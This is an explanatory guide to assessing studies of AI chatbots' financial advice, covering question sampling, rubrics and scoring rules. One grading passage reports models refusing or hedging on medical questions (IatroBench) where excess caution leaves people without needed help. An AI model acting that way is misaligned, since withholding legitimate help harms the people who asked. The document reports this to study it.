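# How to Judge Studies of the Accuracy of AI Financial Advice

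## What does it mean to say that a chatbot's financial advice is accurate?

AI financial advice is accurate to the extent that a chatbot's answers to questions about money are true, complete, right for the person asking and good for that person's finances. Companies, journalists and academics have tried to measure this, and their results differ. In 2026 Saturn, a company that sells AI to financial advisers, reported that chatbots were wrong 57% of the time, while economists at MIT and Stanford found that following chatbots' advice would improve most people's saving and investing. Both findings could be correct, because the two groups measured different things.

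The best-known chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, run on large language models. A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Its developers train it on an enormous body of writing and then on examples of good answers. The chatbot is the product people type into, and it combines the model with the developer's standing instructions and often extra tools such as web search. Without a search tool, the model can't look up current tax rules, and it can fluently describe a pension allowance that is out of date or never existed. A plausible but invented answer is usually called a hallucination.

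### Information, guidance and advice

The law defines "financial advice" more narrowly than most people do. If a saver asks whether to withdraw a pension as a lump sum, an explanation of the tax on withdrawals is factual information, and a list of the saver's options with their pros and cons is guidance. "In your position, leave the money where it is" is a personal recommendation, which counts as advice in the UK. Unbiased's *Financial advice vs guidance*, a consumer page from a firm that matches people with advisers, makes the same distinction: guidance is general and does not tell anyone what to do, while advice is personal and ends in a specific recommendation, usually for a fee. Only authorised businesses may give advice (Insurance Journal, 2026).

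Since 6 April 2026 the UK has also had a category in between, called targeted support, which the law firm Freeths describes in *Targeted support and the advice gap* as a new regulated form of support. It allows a firm to make a suggestion to a group of customers who share characteristics. The *Advice Guidance Boundary Review* by the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), gives the example of a firm that suggests a more sustainable withdrawal rate to a customer who is draining a pension too fast.

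The FCA's position is that users of general-purpose chatbots are not receiving regulated advice, so the same statement about a pension can be regulated advice from an authorised adviser but not from a chatbot. Fatchett's *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* disputes this position. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), an inquiry into AI and consumer finance for the FCA's board, uses the term "advice-like support" for highly personalised help that would count as regulated advice if it came within the FCA's remit.

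In American law, it also matters who is speaking and in what capacity. The Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers people who are in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. A 1996 Labor Department bulletin on workplace retirement plans treated general investment information and model portfolios as education rather than advice. Certified financial planners have a fiduciary duty, meaning a duty to act in the client's best interests. The CFP Board, which certifies them, argues in its notice of Morga's *Some US Adults Are Using AI For Financial Guidance* (2026) that AI cannot fulfil that duty because it lacks a complete understanding of the person's situation. But a human adviser can lack that understanding too. A clearer difference is that a planner has a duty to the client and can be held accountable for it.

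None of these definitions establishes what a test should require. A chatbot that sets out the saver's options without choosing between them has given good guidance but failed to give advice, so researchers need to state which of the two they expected.

### Four things that accuracy can mean

Suppose the saver is 58, lives in England, earns £30,000 a year and has £80,000 in a pension pot. The saver asks a chatbot whether to take it all out now. It replies, "Yes, you can take the whole pot at your age. A quarter is tax-free, and you will pay income tax on the rest."

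Every statement in the reply about access and tax is true under the rules for the 2025–26 tax year, so a grader who checks only stated facts will pass it.

The reply is incomplete, however, because it leaves out what would cost this saver most. Three quarters of the pot, £60,000, would count as income in the year of withdrawal, on top of the salary, and £39,730 of it would be taxed at 40%. The tax on the withdrawal would come to about £19,950. If the saver instead drew the pot in three equal parts over three tax years, each part would stay within the 20% band and the tax would be £12,000, nearly £8,000 less (with the salary and thresholds unchanged, and ignoring growth). The reply also fails to mention that after a withdrawal of this kind, the saver can pay no more than £10,000 a year into such pensions with tax relief. There is always more that a reply could cover, such as state benefits,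 inheritance tax and pension scams, so somebody has to decide which omissions matter.

Advice can also be judged on suitability, meaning whether it fits the person. If the pot is all this saver has for retirement besides the state pension, emptying it at 58 is hard to defend. If the saver also has a second, larger pension and a credit card debt at 25% interest, taking some of the money may be sensible. The chatbot can't distinguish the two cases unless the saver supplies the facts or it asks for them. Danielle Harrison, a financial planner in Missouri, asked an AI model how to structure her firm after her husband joined it. By her account in Michigan Public's *AI chatbots are offering financial advice. Should you trust them?*, the model confidently recommended an S corporation, a form with some tax advantages, but recommended an LLC, another type of company, after she added more information.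 This is one anecdote from someone who sells human advice, but any answer can fit the question without fitting the person if the question leaves out relevant facts.

In the last sense, advice is accurate if following it leaves the saver better off. Measuring this outcome requires a baseline to compare the advice with. Even crude advice to leave the pot alone may do a lot of good if the saver would otherwise have moved it all into a current account, but the same advice might be worse than a careful human adviser's. Outcomes also depend on luck. Leaving the pot invested can be the right decision and still turn out badly if markets fall the next year, so an outcome study has to estimate results over many possible futures, as the MIT and Stanford economists did by simulation.

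Asking people how a chatbot's advice turned out is a poor way to measure its accuracy. Intuit Credit Karma, a US personal finance company, surveyed 1,019 American adults in August 2025 and published the results in its own article in the Miami Herald, *The rise of fin-AI*. Of those who had acted on financial advice from AI, 80% said it had improved their finances and 52% said it had led them to make a poor decision or mistake, so at least 32% reported both. Neither figure shows what would have happened to the same people without the chatbot.

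An answer can be accurate in one of these four senses and inaccurate in another. If it quotes last year's tax threshold but steers the saver away from a ruinous withdrawal, it is factually wrong and still leaves the saver better off. Following the reply above could cost the saver £8,000, even though its facts are right.

### From a question to a headline figure

The single accuracy percentage a study reports is the result of several steps. Researchers assemble a question set, the distinct questions they will put to the models. They ask those questions under a particular configuration, meaning the exact model version, free or paid tier, reasoning setting, web access and instructions. A grader, who may be a person or another language model, compares each answer with a rubric, the written list of points it must contain or avoid. A scoring rule turns the grader's marks into a verdict or a score,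 and the researchers average the results over questions and models to get the headline percentage. Their choices at each step can change that percentage without any chatbot getting better or worse.

A chatbot's measured accuracy depends on the questions it is asked and how it is configured. Finance experts told Michigan Public that AI does best with very basic questions and with very detailed ones from users who provide a lot of data, and that it makes mistakes on questions in between. If they are right, a question set made up mostly of definitions will produce a much lower error rate than one full of personal dilemmas with key details missing. Configuration matters most where rules change. A model with web access can find this year's pension allowance, while the same model without it may repeat an old one.

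Researchers also have to choose which reply counts as the chatbot's answer. A study that graded the first reply to Harrison would have recorded "S corporation", while one that let the conversation continue would have recorded "LLC".

The rubric is where the four meanings enter, usually without anyone naming them. A rubric for the pension question might contain five points:

- a quarter of the pot is tax-free
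- the rest counts as income
- a large withdrawal can push the saver into a higher tax band
- it limits later contributions
- the answer should ask what the money is for before recommending anything

The first two criteria test facts, the next two test completeness, and the last tests suitability. The chatbot's reply meets only the first two, so it gets a perfect score if the study grades only facts and two out of five if it grades all the criteria.

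Some questions have no agreed answer to put in a rubric. Dannell Stuart, president of the advisory firm Mission Wealth, describes two cases in InvestmentNews' *AI told this client when to retire. Mission Wealth's advisors disagreed* (2026). In the first, clients typed in their own assumptions and AI ran a simulation that showed they could afford to retire, but the firm's planning software showed that they could not. Someone with the inputs to both calculations could check the answer. In the second, a client asked AI whether to sell a security after its price fell, and the firm's adviser recommended buying more. Competent advisers differ on this kind of judgement about the future, so a grader from this firm might well fail an answer that a grader from another firm would pass.

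The scoring rule can change the reported accuracy more than any of the factors above. Suppose a chatbot has a 90% chance of meeting each of five rubric points, independently of the others. With partial credit, where an answer earns a share of the marks for each point it meets, the chatbot scores 90% on average. With all-pass grading, where one missed point fails the whole answer, it passes only 59% of the time (0.9 to the fifth power). A press release could report either the 90% score or the 41% failure rate for the same set of answers.

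The last step, averaging the results, can mislead. If one chatbot fails 30% of questions and another fails 70%, the plain average is 50%, which describes neither of them. If four fifths of users use the better one, the failure rate across users is 38%. And unless the researchers weight errors by their cost, a missed £8,000 tax bill counts as much as a misnamed form.

### How many people ask chatbots about money

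How much the figure matters depends on how many people ask chatbots for financial advice. The best official evidence comes from the UK, where the research firm Yonder surveyed 5,026 adults with bank accounts in April 2026 for the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*. Of those who do any personal finance tasks, 16% said they currently use AI for at least one. Mills specifies that this group is 92% of the sample, so the AI users are about 15% of everyone surveyed. About 15% of the 52.1 million financial services customers that the FCA counts in the UK is nearly eight million people.

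Among people who use AI for such tasks, 61% have it suggest what they should do based on information they provide. That is roughly 9% of adults, which matches the share of consumers who, according to Mills, use traditional financial advice. The two figures come from different surveys and the match is partly luck, but the number of people getting advice-like support from chatbots is now comparable to the number using regulated advice.

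Many people who use AI for their finances have less protection than they think. When the FCA survey asked what people could do if investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool went wrong, 41% of these users picked at least one route to redress that does not exist, compared with 21% of everyone surveyed. Of the same users, 57% consider such tools reliable for financial information or advice, compared with 26% of all adults. They may have learned from experience that the answers are good, or people who already trusted chatbots may be the ones who use them. An opinion survey cannot show which explanation is right, which is a good reason to test the answers themselves.

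Of people who used AI to shop for a financial product, between 62% and 80%, depending on the product, compared its answers with other sources, and between 14% and 25% followed its suggestion. Debt advisers told the Mills Review that they had had to guide people towards safer options after a chatbot gave them wrong information, though nobody has counted such cases.

Other surveys give very different shares. Gallup, working with the investment firm Edward Jones, asked Americans where they had sought financial guidance. Kemp reports the results in *Where Americans and Canadians Turn for Financial Guidance*, and Georgia CEO's *More than Half of Americans Report Ongoing Financial Stress and Strain* (2026) gives the US sample as 5,075 adults aged 21 and over. The data company J.D. Power asked 4,000 people about their financial health. In Britain, RED C Research polled 2,000 adults at its own expense,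 and Lloyds Banking Group asked about AI in its annual Consumer Digital Index, which FF News' *Brits Bank on Tech* (2026) covered.

| Survey | People counted | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCA, UK | Adults who do at least one money task | Currently use AI for one | 16% |
| FCA, UK | Adults who have used AI | Currently use AI for a money task | 23% |
| RED C Research, UK | All adults | Used AI to help make financial decisions, past 12 months | 17% |
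| Lloyds, in FF News, UK | All adults | Used AI to help manage money, past 12 months | 56% |
| Gallup, in Kemp, US | Adults who sought financial guidance in the past year | Sought it from AI tools | 18% |
| J.D. Power, in Michigan Public, US | All respondents | Turned to AI to help manage finances, past three months | 40% |
| Intuit, in Miami Herald, US | Adults who have used generative AI | Have used it to seek financial advice, no period stated | 66% |

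Part of the spread comes from whom each percentage counts. Intuit's 66% counts only people who have used generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Gallup's 18% excludes the quarter of Americans who sought no guidance from anyone, and as a share of all adults it is closer to 13% or 14%. But these differences don't explain the whole spread. In the FCA's survey, counting only AI users raises the share from 16% to 23%, still far below Intuit's 66%.

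Some of the remaining differences between the figures come from the questions' wording and the period they cover. A single question asked two years ago counts under "have used" but not under "currently use". Similarly, a request for a cheaper shopping list counts under "help manage your finances" but probably not under "make financial decisions". A longer period should give a higher share, yet J.D. Power's figure for three months was more than twice Gallup's for a year, so the broader wording or the choice of respondents must have outweighed the effect of the shorter period. The gap between Lloyds and RED C is harder to explain. Both report on all UK adults over 12 months, and the change from "manage money" to "make financial decisions" seems too small to explain a difference of 39 points. For the UK, the FCA's figure deserves the most weight because the regulator published its questions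 and the number of people who answered each, and RED C independently found a similar share.

News reports often misstate which group a percentage describes. The Fortune headline over Morga (2026), *20% of Americans are already using AI for financial advice*, applied Gallup's figure for people who sought financial guidance to the whole population. InvestmentNews likewise reported the 18% as a share of US adults. Fortune (2025) had earlier reported that two thirds of those who used AI for financial advice had followed it. According to Intuit's own account, two thirds of AI users had sought such advice, and 85% of those had acted on it. CNBC's *Turning to AI For Money Advice Has Risks, Top-Ranked Advisor Says* reported the two-thirds figure correctly.

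A percentage can represent few people, as the pension figures show. Corporate Adviser, citing the Mills Review, reported that 29% of people who had looked for pension advice in the past year were using AI, and noted that this whole group was only 5% of respondents. The survey question was about shopping for, taking out or switching a pension product, which is not quite the same as looking for advice. Either way, 29% of that 5% is about 73 people.

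## How should the test questions be chosen?

A chatbot's error rate is the share of a group of questions that it answers wrongly, so "wrong 30% of the time" means little unless the reader knows which questions are in the group. They might be all the questions British adults ask chatbots about money in a year, only those that people over 55 ask about pensions, or 50 problems from a tax exam. A sound study specifies the group of questions it is meant to describe, then draws a sample in which each kind of question has the same share as it has in the whole group.

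NIST's *New Report* (2026), from the US government's standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a test's fixed list of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across all similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Headlines about chatbots nearly always make claims about generalized accuracy, since hardly anyone cares how a chatbot did on one particular list. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI testing, asks researchers to state the population of questions they intend to cover before interpreting a difference in scores. Few researchers do the sampling this would require. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models and found that 17% used random or stratified sampling, while 12% relied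 entirely on the questions that were easiest to get.

### Where the questions come from

The sampling frame is the source from which a study draws its questions. No frame matches the population exactly, because each AI company sees only its own users' conversations and outsiders see almost none.

Search data are cheap and record what people really typed. Which?, a British consumer organisation, used search trends to pick questions for a 2026 test. But people write less in a search box than they do to a chatbot. *Active Learning of Approximate LLM Ranking for Energy-Efficient Retrieval of Long Queries* (2026) cites an old log of about 15 million queries to the MSN search engine, in which the average query had 2.4 words and 90% had fewer than five. When the MIT and Stanford economists Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues had American adults write to a chatbot for *AI Financial Advice* (2026),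 the descriptions of their finances averaged 43 words and the requests for advice 27. *Search Arena* (2025) reports that people's prompts to chatbots with web search are broader and more complex than the questions in a standard factual test, and often call for analysis. Search data therefore over-represent short, general questions that some web page already answers.

Chat logs are the closest source to the questions people really ask, but they cover only one product's users. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses a random sample of a million conversations with the company's chatbot, reduced to about 639,000 after filtering for unique users. Roughly 38,000 of those sought personal guidance, and 11% of these, or about 4,100, concerned personal finance. The count excludes requests for objective information, so it would include "should I clear my credit card first?"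 but not "what is the tax-free allowance?" Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's users are not a representative sample of the population.

Researchers outside AI companies have to use donated chat logs. The best known is WildChat, which *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) describes as a million ChatGPT conversations from people who opted in on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, between April 2023 and May 2024. In a set built from WildChat, *From Chat Logs to Collective Insights* (2025) counted 934 conversations under investments and financial markets and 47 under financial management and housing. A test of financial advice drawn from such a log would be mostly about markets, and its questions would come from people who use a site for AI developers.

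A survey can reach people who don't appear in the logs, but it tells them what to write about. Choukhmane and colleagues asked for prompts on spending and investing, so questions about insurance or mortgages appear only by chance. Their sample has too many unemployed people and too few people over 70 or on the lowest incomes. About half of the respondents had not used AI for financial advice in the previous three months, so some of the prompts are guesses at what they would type.

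Online forums supply many real questions. *Synthesizing Behaviorally-Grounded Reasoning Chains* (2025) used Reddit's personal finance forums to build a set of about 19,000 samples in eight categories, and praises the source for its complex scenarios. But forum questions overrepresent complex situations, such as an inheritance combined with a divorce and two mortgages, because people usually look up simple facts like this year's pension allowance without posting.

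Test questions drawn from financial advisers' files over-represent the concerns of people who can pay for advice. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, note that the cost of advice excludes a large part of the population. Such a test set will probably have many questions about inheritance tax and few about overdrafts.

Experts who write their own test questions can cover exactly the topics they want, but they tend to choose topics that interest experts. For the *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025), professionals from banks, hedge funds and startups wrote 537 questions, organised by how complex each task is and how often it comes up in investment banking. The benchmark may be a good test of an analyst's assistant, but a score on it is almost no guide to how well an AI answers household money questions.

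To support a claim about ordinary use, a study would ideally draw its questions at random from the logs of several chatbots. Prompts from a representative survey are the best substitute available to independent researchers. The other sources of questions suit narrower claims, provided the study makes only those claims.

### How the mix changes the score

Suppose a model correctly answers 80% of easy questions and 20% of hard ones. On a set that is 70% easy and 30% hard, it scores 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20% = 62%. On a set that is 30% easy and 70% hard, it scores 38%. The model is the same and the grading is correct in both cases, but the mix of questions could determine whether a press release reports that chatbots are mostly right or mostly wrong about money.

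The standard remedy is to divide the population into groups, called strata, sample within each one, and weight the results by each stratum's share of the population. The sample doesn't need to have the same proportions as the population. With 50 easy and 50 hard questions, the model above would get 50 right out of 100, and weights of 70 and 30 would bring the figure back to 62%. Researchers can therefore ask enough hard questions to measure accuracy on them without exaggerating how common they are. They should also report the results for each stratum, so that a reader who disagrees about the mix can recalculate the overall figure.

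A study could instead weight each question by how much a wrong answer would cost the asker. Suppose that cost is £100 for an easy question and £5,000 for a hard one. In 100 questions on the 70:30 mix, £7,000 is at stake on the easy ones and £150,000 on the hard ones. The model's correct answers protect £35,600 of that £157,000, so its score falls from 62% to 23%. A study can reasonably weight by frequency, to estimate how often a chatbot will be wrong, or by cost, to estimate how much money its mistakes could lose, but it should specify which weighting its headline score uses.

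Difficulty is a poor basis for stratifying questions, because question writers are bad at judging which questions models will get wrong. NIST's researchers analysed the results of 22 models on a set of difficult science questions and found only a weak relationship between the writers' difficulty labels and the models' performance. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), which tests whether models give useful advice or mere comfort, includes an example from personal finance. A 60-year-old with $40,000 in retirement savings asks, "Am I on track?" The question is labelled "moderate" because a non-expert might not know how far short $40,000 falls. A model has probably read that savings benchmark thousands of times, so any difficulty lies in telling the person plainly. It is better to stratify by features that anyone can check, such as whether the answer depends on the asker's circumstances, whether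 the relevant rule changed in the past year, and how many calculations the answer takes.

Topic and country are easier to establish. Country matters a great deal in financial advice because tax, pensions and insurance follow national rules, and English-language models are trained on a lot of American text. In a British study, the share of questions that mention Britain should match the share of real users who mention it, which again can only be measured from the logs. Adding "in the UK" to every question makes the test easier than real life, and never adding it may make the test harder.

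There is also a case for stratifying the questions by type of user, since a single average over all users would hide differences between them. *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) put finance and health questions derived from Reddit posts to three chatbots and had another model rate the safety of the answers on a seven-point scale. When the grader had no information about the user, the answers averaged 5, or "safe". When it saw the profile of a highly vulnerable user, such as someone with a low income, heavy debts and nobody to turn to, the average for the same answers fell to 3, or "somewhat unsafe". For moderately vulnerable users asking about money, ratings with and without the profile were about the same. No human experts checked the grader's ratings, so the two-point drop for highly vulnerable users is a rough figure, but their ratings dropped for all three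 chatbots.

### Choosing questions after seeing the answers

Even with a careful sampling frame and sensible strata, a study's error rate can mislead if researchers choose the final questions after seeing how the models did. Suppose a model gets 40 of 200 questions wrong, an error rate of 20%. If the researchers then drop 100 of the questions it answered correctly because they seem too easy, its error rate doubles to 40%. This can happen without any intent to deceive, for example if an editor asks for "the more revealing examples."

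AI researchers sometimes openly choose questions that a model has failed, to keep tests from becoming too easy. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) examined sets in which people had kept or written questions because a particular model failed them. The sets were harder for every model, but disproportionately hard for the one used in the selection. This makes both the error rate on such a set and comparisons between models suspect. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, handled the problem well by reporting separate results for its 437 questions filtered against OpenAI's GPT-3 and its 380 unfiltered ones. A study of financial advice could do the same, or settle its list of questions before trying any of them on a model.

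Trick questions can also distort an overall error rate, even when the researchers write them in advance. Some contain a false premise, and others are deliberately messy. *FinTrust* (2025), a test of trustworthiness in finance, includes questions with misspellings and missing information. Both kinds are worth asking because real people misremember rules and type badly, but they should count towards the overall error rate only in proportion to how often people make these mistakes. If 2% of savers have the allowance wrong but 10% of the questions state it wrongly, the trick questions count five times too heavily. Reporting their results separately is useful for finding weaknesses.

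### Vague questions and missing facts

Researchers tend to write better questions than the public does, so a test of polished questions will tend to overstate the quality of the advice the public gets. "Regular people are not writing their prompts the way a finance professor is," Choukhmane told MIT Sloan. Only 34% of his respondents gave any dollar amount when describing their finances. When his team used a structured prompt with full details and stated assumptions instead, the advice moved closer to economic theory in some respects.

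Adding the facts that real users would volunteer helps with this, but the grader still needs to know who is asking. Kempermann and colleagues asked regular chatbot users which personal details they would mention, and asked professionals which details mattered most. The two lists were much alike. They then added up to five of these details to each question. For the most vulnerable users, the safety rating rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the rating from a grader who knew nothing about the user.

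In real use, a chatbot can ask the user questions before giving advice. If a test accepts only one reply, a grader looking for a recommendation will fail "How much do you earn, and do you have other savings?", even though that may be the best possible reply. Tests like this can therefore make a chatbot look worse than it is.

Test questions that supply every detail at once can also make a chatbot look more accurate than it would be in a real conversation. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) compared 15 models on complete, one-message instructions and on simulated conversations that revealed the details gradually. Performance in the conversations was 39% lower on average over six tasks, largely because models guessed at missing details early and then stuck to their guesses. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that the simulated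 users never corrected a wrong assumption, as many real people would. It recovered much of the lost performance by having a second system restate what the user meant. None of these tasks was financial advice, and the models in the 2025 study are now old, so the 39% figure shouldn't be assumed to apply to a chatbot answering pension questions today.

Studies with real people, however, suggest that advice can go wrong when users and models exchange facts. Takayanagi and colleagues had 64 participants play investors with set preferences, which a model tried to discover by asking questions. It often did this as well as human advisers, but when it got the preferences wrong, its advice did little good or steered people towards unsuitable investments. In a randomised health study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, models did well on medical cases alone, but members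 of the public who used them were no better than a control group at judging how urgent a case was, partly because they left out relevant information. Two common ways of testing medical models failed to reveal this problem. If the same is true of financial questions, a study of ordinary use needs at least some conversations with real users.

### The two Which? tests

Which? has run two tests that illustrate these choices. In September 2025, it put 40 questions to six tools: ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI, the search chatbot Perplexity, and AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. The questions covered money, law, health and diet, and consumer rights and travel. Researchers used a UK internet address and a clean browser each time, and Which? experts marked the answers for accuracy, relevance, clarity, usefulness and ethical responsibility, which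 includes warning people to consult a professional. In its method notes, Which? calls the questions "common" but doesn't explain how they were chosen or how many were about money. An even split across the four topics would mean ten questions about money.

The 2026 test covered only money. Which? asked the free versions of the same tools, except Meta AI, 15 questions about pensions, debt, investing, saving, insurance, equity release (borrowing against the value of a home), tax and mortgages. Josh Wilson, the journalist who ran the test, told Rowe in *Can AI replace financial advice?* that his team chose 15 of the most-searched questions across those topics. Experts again marked the answers under five headings, and honesty was now a separate heading.

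| Tool | Overall, 40 questions on four subjects (2025) | Overall, 15 money questions (2026) | Accuracy, 15 money questions (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 69% | 68% | 67% |
| Copilot | 68% | 66% | 66% |
| Google AI Overviews | 70% | 63% | 61% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 60% | 58% |
| Perplexity | 71% | 60% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 55% | not tested | not tested |

These are average marks, so 58% for accuracy doesn't mean that 42% of the answers were wrong. Perplexity went from first place to joint last, but the questions, the marking scheme and the tools all changed between the tests, so we can't tell which change was responsible. Google showed an AI Overview for only 28 of the 40 questions, so Which? scaled the score up to 70% and called it comparable with the others. The scores are comparable only if the 28 questions were as hard as the other 12. If Google shows overviews mainly where the answer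 is easy to find, the 70% is too high.

The errors are more informative than the averages. In the 2025 test described in Laughlin's *Can you trust AI?*, each subject included one question with a deliberate mistake or garbled wording. The money question asked how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance", when the yearly limit for these tax-free accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the error and gave advice that could have led someone to break the rules, while Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity corrected it. When asked about tax codes and refunds, ChatGPT and Perplexity linked to firms that charge high fees as well as to the free government service. Outside personal finance, ChatGPT wrongly said travel insurance was mandatory for visits to Schengen countries, Copilot promised a full refund for any delayed or cancelled flight, and Gemini advised withholding money from a bad builder, which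 could put the customer in breach of contract.

In 2026 the tools did best when asked how to clear debts, what the state pension pays and how equity release works, all questions with settled answers on many websites. They did badly on questions whose answers change often. Asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT named a product that did not exist, Copilot quoted wrong rates and the other three missed the best ones. Copilot and AI Overviews gave capital gains tax rates that had not applied since October 2024, and ChatGPT sent people with lost pensions to a service that no longer exists.

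Wilson deliberately left the UK out of a question about travel insurance for existing medical conditions. ChatGPT and Gemini replied that insurers look back 60 to 180 days, but British insurers generally ask about at least the past two to five years. The mortgage question tested whether the tools would ask for missing facts. ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity asked for both salary and deposit, but the two Google tools at first asked only for salary.

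OpenAI replied that its own tests with search switched on gave different results, which is a dispute about configuration. Google objected to the questions, telling Which? that the report seemed to rest on "just 15 queries, which is not a representative sample size".

A test set can be too small or unrepresentative, and these are separate faults. A small sample leaves a wide margin of error, and 15 questions is certainly small. But a larger set is not necessarily more representative, and Bean and colleagues point out that a small, well-designed set can support a claim better than a larger one. If Which? had used the 1,500 most-searched money questions, chance would have affected the score less, but the set would still have reflected what people type into search engines rather than what they ask chatbots. Fifteen questions drawn at random from chat logs would have avoided that bias, though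 the score would still have been imprecise.

Google is right that the question set is unrepresentative, though it didn't give these reasons. Which? chose popular questions from a range of topics instead of drawing them at random, weighted them equally regardless of how often people ask them, and worded at least one to test whether the tools would make a mistake. The net effect is hard to guess, because popular searches have well-documented answers, which helps the chatbots, but questions that depend on current savings rates or don't name a country are harder for them.

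Wilson's defence is that "if we can get these responses, anybody can get these responses", and that even one bad answer in ten or twenty would do a lot of harm because so many people use these tools. The first point is sound, since an invented savings account shows that ChatGPT could invent one, however Which? picked the question. But a test of 15 questions can't show whether that happens to one user in ten or one in a thousand. To find out, someone would have to sample what people actually ask, and Google, which has records of both searches and Gemini conversations, is far better placed to do that than Which? is.

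## How should the answers be graded?

The chatbot's reply about the £80,000 pension pot scores full marks or two out of five, depending on the rubric. Readers can check when the researchers wrote the rubric, who applied it, and how marks were converted into a pass or a fail, even though most can't regrade the answers themselves.

### Writing the rubric

Researchers should write the rubric before they read any answers. Someone who has just read ten replies that leave out the limit on later pension contributions may well make that limit a required point, while someone who was impressed by the replies may drop it. For *FinRiskAtlas*, a Chinese-language test of financial risk review, Zhong, Zhu and colleagues (2026) decided on the inputs, required outputs and scoring method before they ran any model.

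A rubric written in advance can miss good answers that nobody thought of. To avoid this in *First, do NOHARM*, a test of medical advice, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) asked eight language models for good and bad recommendations on 100 cases, merged the 17,278 suggestions into 4,249 distinct actions, and had physicians rate each one. The resulting rubric covered a wide range of possible answers, even though the physicians had not graded any particular model's reply. A smaller study can allow late additions to the rubric, provided the researchers log them and regrade every answer against the new version.

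Every factual point in a rubric needs an official source and a date, because pension allowances, for example, can change from one tax year to the next. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links each medical claim in its rubrics to at least one source. It also matches the wording to the strength of the evidence, so "should be considered" and "diagnostic of" are different requirements. A rubric for financial advice should likewise distinguish a tax rule from a rule of thumb, such as keeping three months' spending in cash.

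Answer keys can be wrong too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audited a set of American tax problems in which one key gave a refund of $16,552 when the correct figure, which a model had given, was $16,387. The program that extracted the model's answer had also picked up an amount from an earlier sentence instead of the final amount. Either error could have caused the correct answer to be marked wrong. A grader who checks only the final amount can also miss a model's mistakes. In another problem, a model made a $1,000 mistake in adding up tax credits but still reached the right final amount, because the credits exceeded the tax either way.

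Each point should be small enough for a grader to mark yes or no. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a test of finance and legal questions from the data company Scale AI, 182 professionals wrote 10 to 30 points per question. Each point had to contain a single requirement and all the information needed to mark it, and no two points could penalise the same mistake.

### Errors, omissions and harm

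A study should count false statements and missing warnings separately. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, omissions accounted for more than 80% of the severe errors, so a grader who looked only for false statements would have missed most of those errors. The costliest fault in the pension reply was also an omission.

A grading rubric can easily miss omissions. *IatroBench* (Gringras, 2026) tested models on medical questions where too much caution is dangerous, such as how to come off a sedative safely when no doctor is available. One model grader, following a detailed protocol, found harmful omissions in 551 answers. A second model grader, using a simpler rubric, gave 477 of those answers a clean score. Two physicians who used the simpler rubric agreed with the second grader about as well as they agreed with each other. Gringras attributes the problem to the rubric, which limited the penalty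 for any refusal that referred the patient to usable help. The first grader was also a model, so 477 isn't a firm count of missed omissions. But a rubric for financial advice that gives credit for "speak to a financial adviser" could have the same weakness.

Studies should also weight points by the likely harm. The best-known precedent is HealthBench, a medical test that OpenAI introduced in 2025. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) describe how it works in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, where they use it to test their own company's product. HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each with its own criteria, which physicians wrote and gave values from −10 to +10. Positive criteria describe what a good answer contains, and negative ones describe faults. The grader decides which criteria the answer meets, adds up their values, and divides by the total of the positive values. Any result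 below zero becomes zero.

In one example, a patient with haemophilia has a joint bleed and falling blood pressure. The rubric gives 10 points for an immediate instruction to call for help, 7 for mentioning fluids and 8 for a specific dose of clotting factor, and it deducts 10 for failing to direct the user to emergency help. The product's answer mentioned fluids but gave no dose and no instruction to call for help. It earned 7 − 10 = −3 points out of a possible 25, so its score was 0. Without the negative criterion it would have scored 28%. The rubric penalises the same omission twice, which *PRBench*'s rules forbid. A penalty this heavy may be right when a patient could bleed to death, but the rubric's writer should choose it deliberately.

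*GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench's physicians weighted their criteria without a stated rationale or a formal link to medical guidelines, so different questions may follow different standards. Financial rubrics can partly avoid this problem because much of the harm from bad financial advice can be measured in money. Suppose the pension rubric gives 3 points for the tax-free quarter, 5 for the rest counting as income, 9 for the higher tax band, 5 for the limit on later contributions and 8 for asking what the money is for. The reply meets the first two criteria, so it earns 8 of 30 points, or 27%. It would score 40% if all five criteria counted equally.

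### All-pass grading or partial credit

If a chatbot meets each required point 90% of the time, independently of the others, 59% of its answers pass under all-pass grading when there are five points. With eight points, 43% pass (0.9⁸) and 57% fail, while the average under partial credit is still 90%. That 57% matches Saturn's headline figure by coincidence, but any claim that chatbots are "wrong" some percentage of the time depends on a pass rule.

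The number of points in the rubric matters as much as the rule for passing. If an answer must meet every point to pass, a chatbot that meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, would pass 73% of the time with three points and 19% with 16, the median number for finance questions in *PRBench*. To pass 90% of the time with eight points, it would have to meet each one 98.7% of the time. A study that reports only an all-pass rate should publish the number of points per question.

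Real mistakes are rarely independent. If all the chatbot's misses were in the same tenth of its answers, 90% of the answers would pass, but if no answer had more than one miss, only 20% would. The average score on individual points is 90% in both cases, so readers can't calculate either the average or the pass rate from the other alone.

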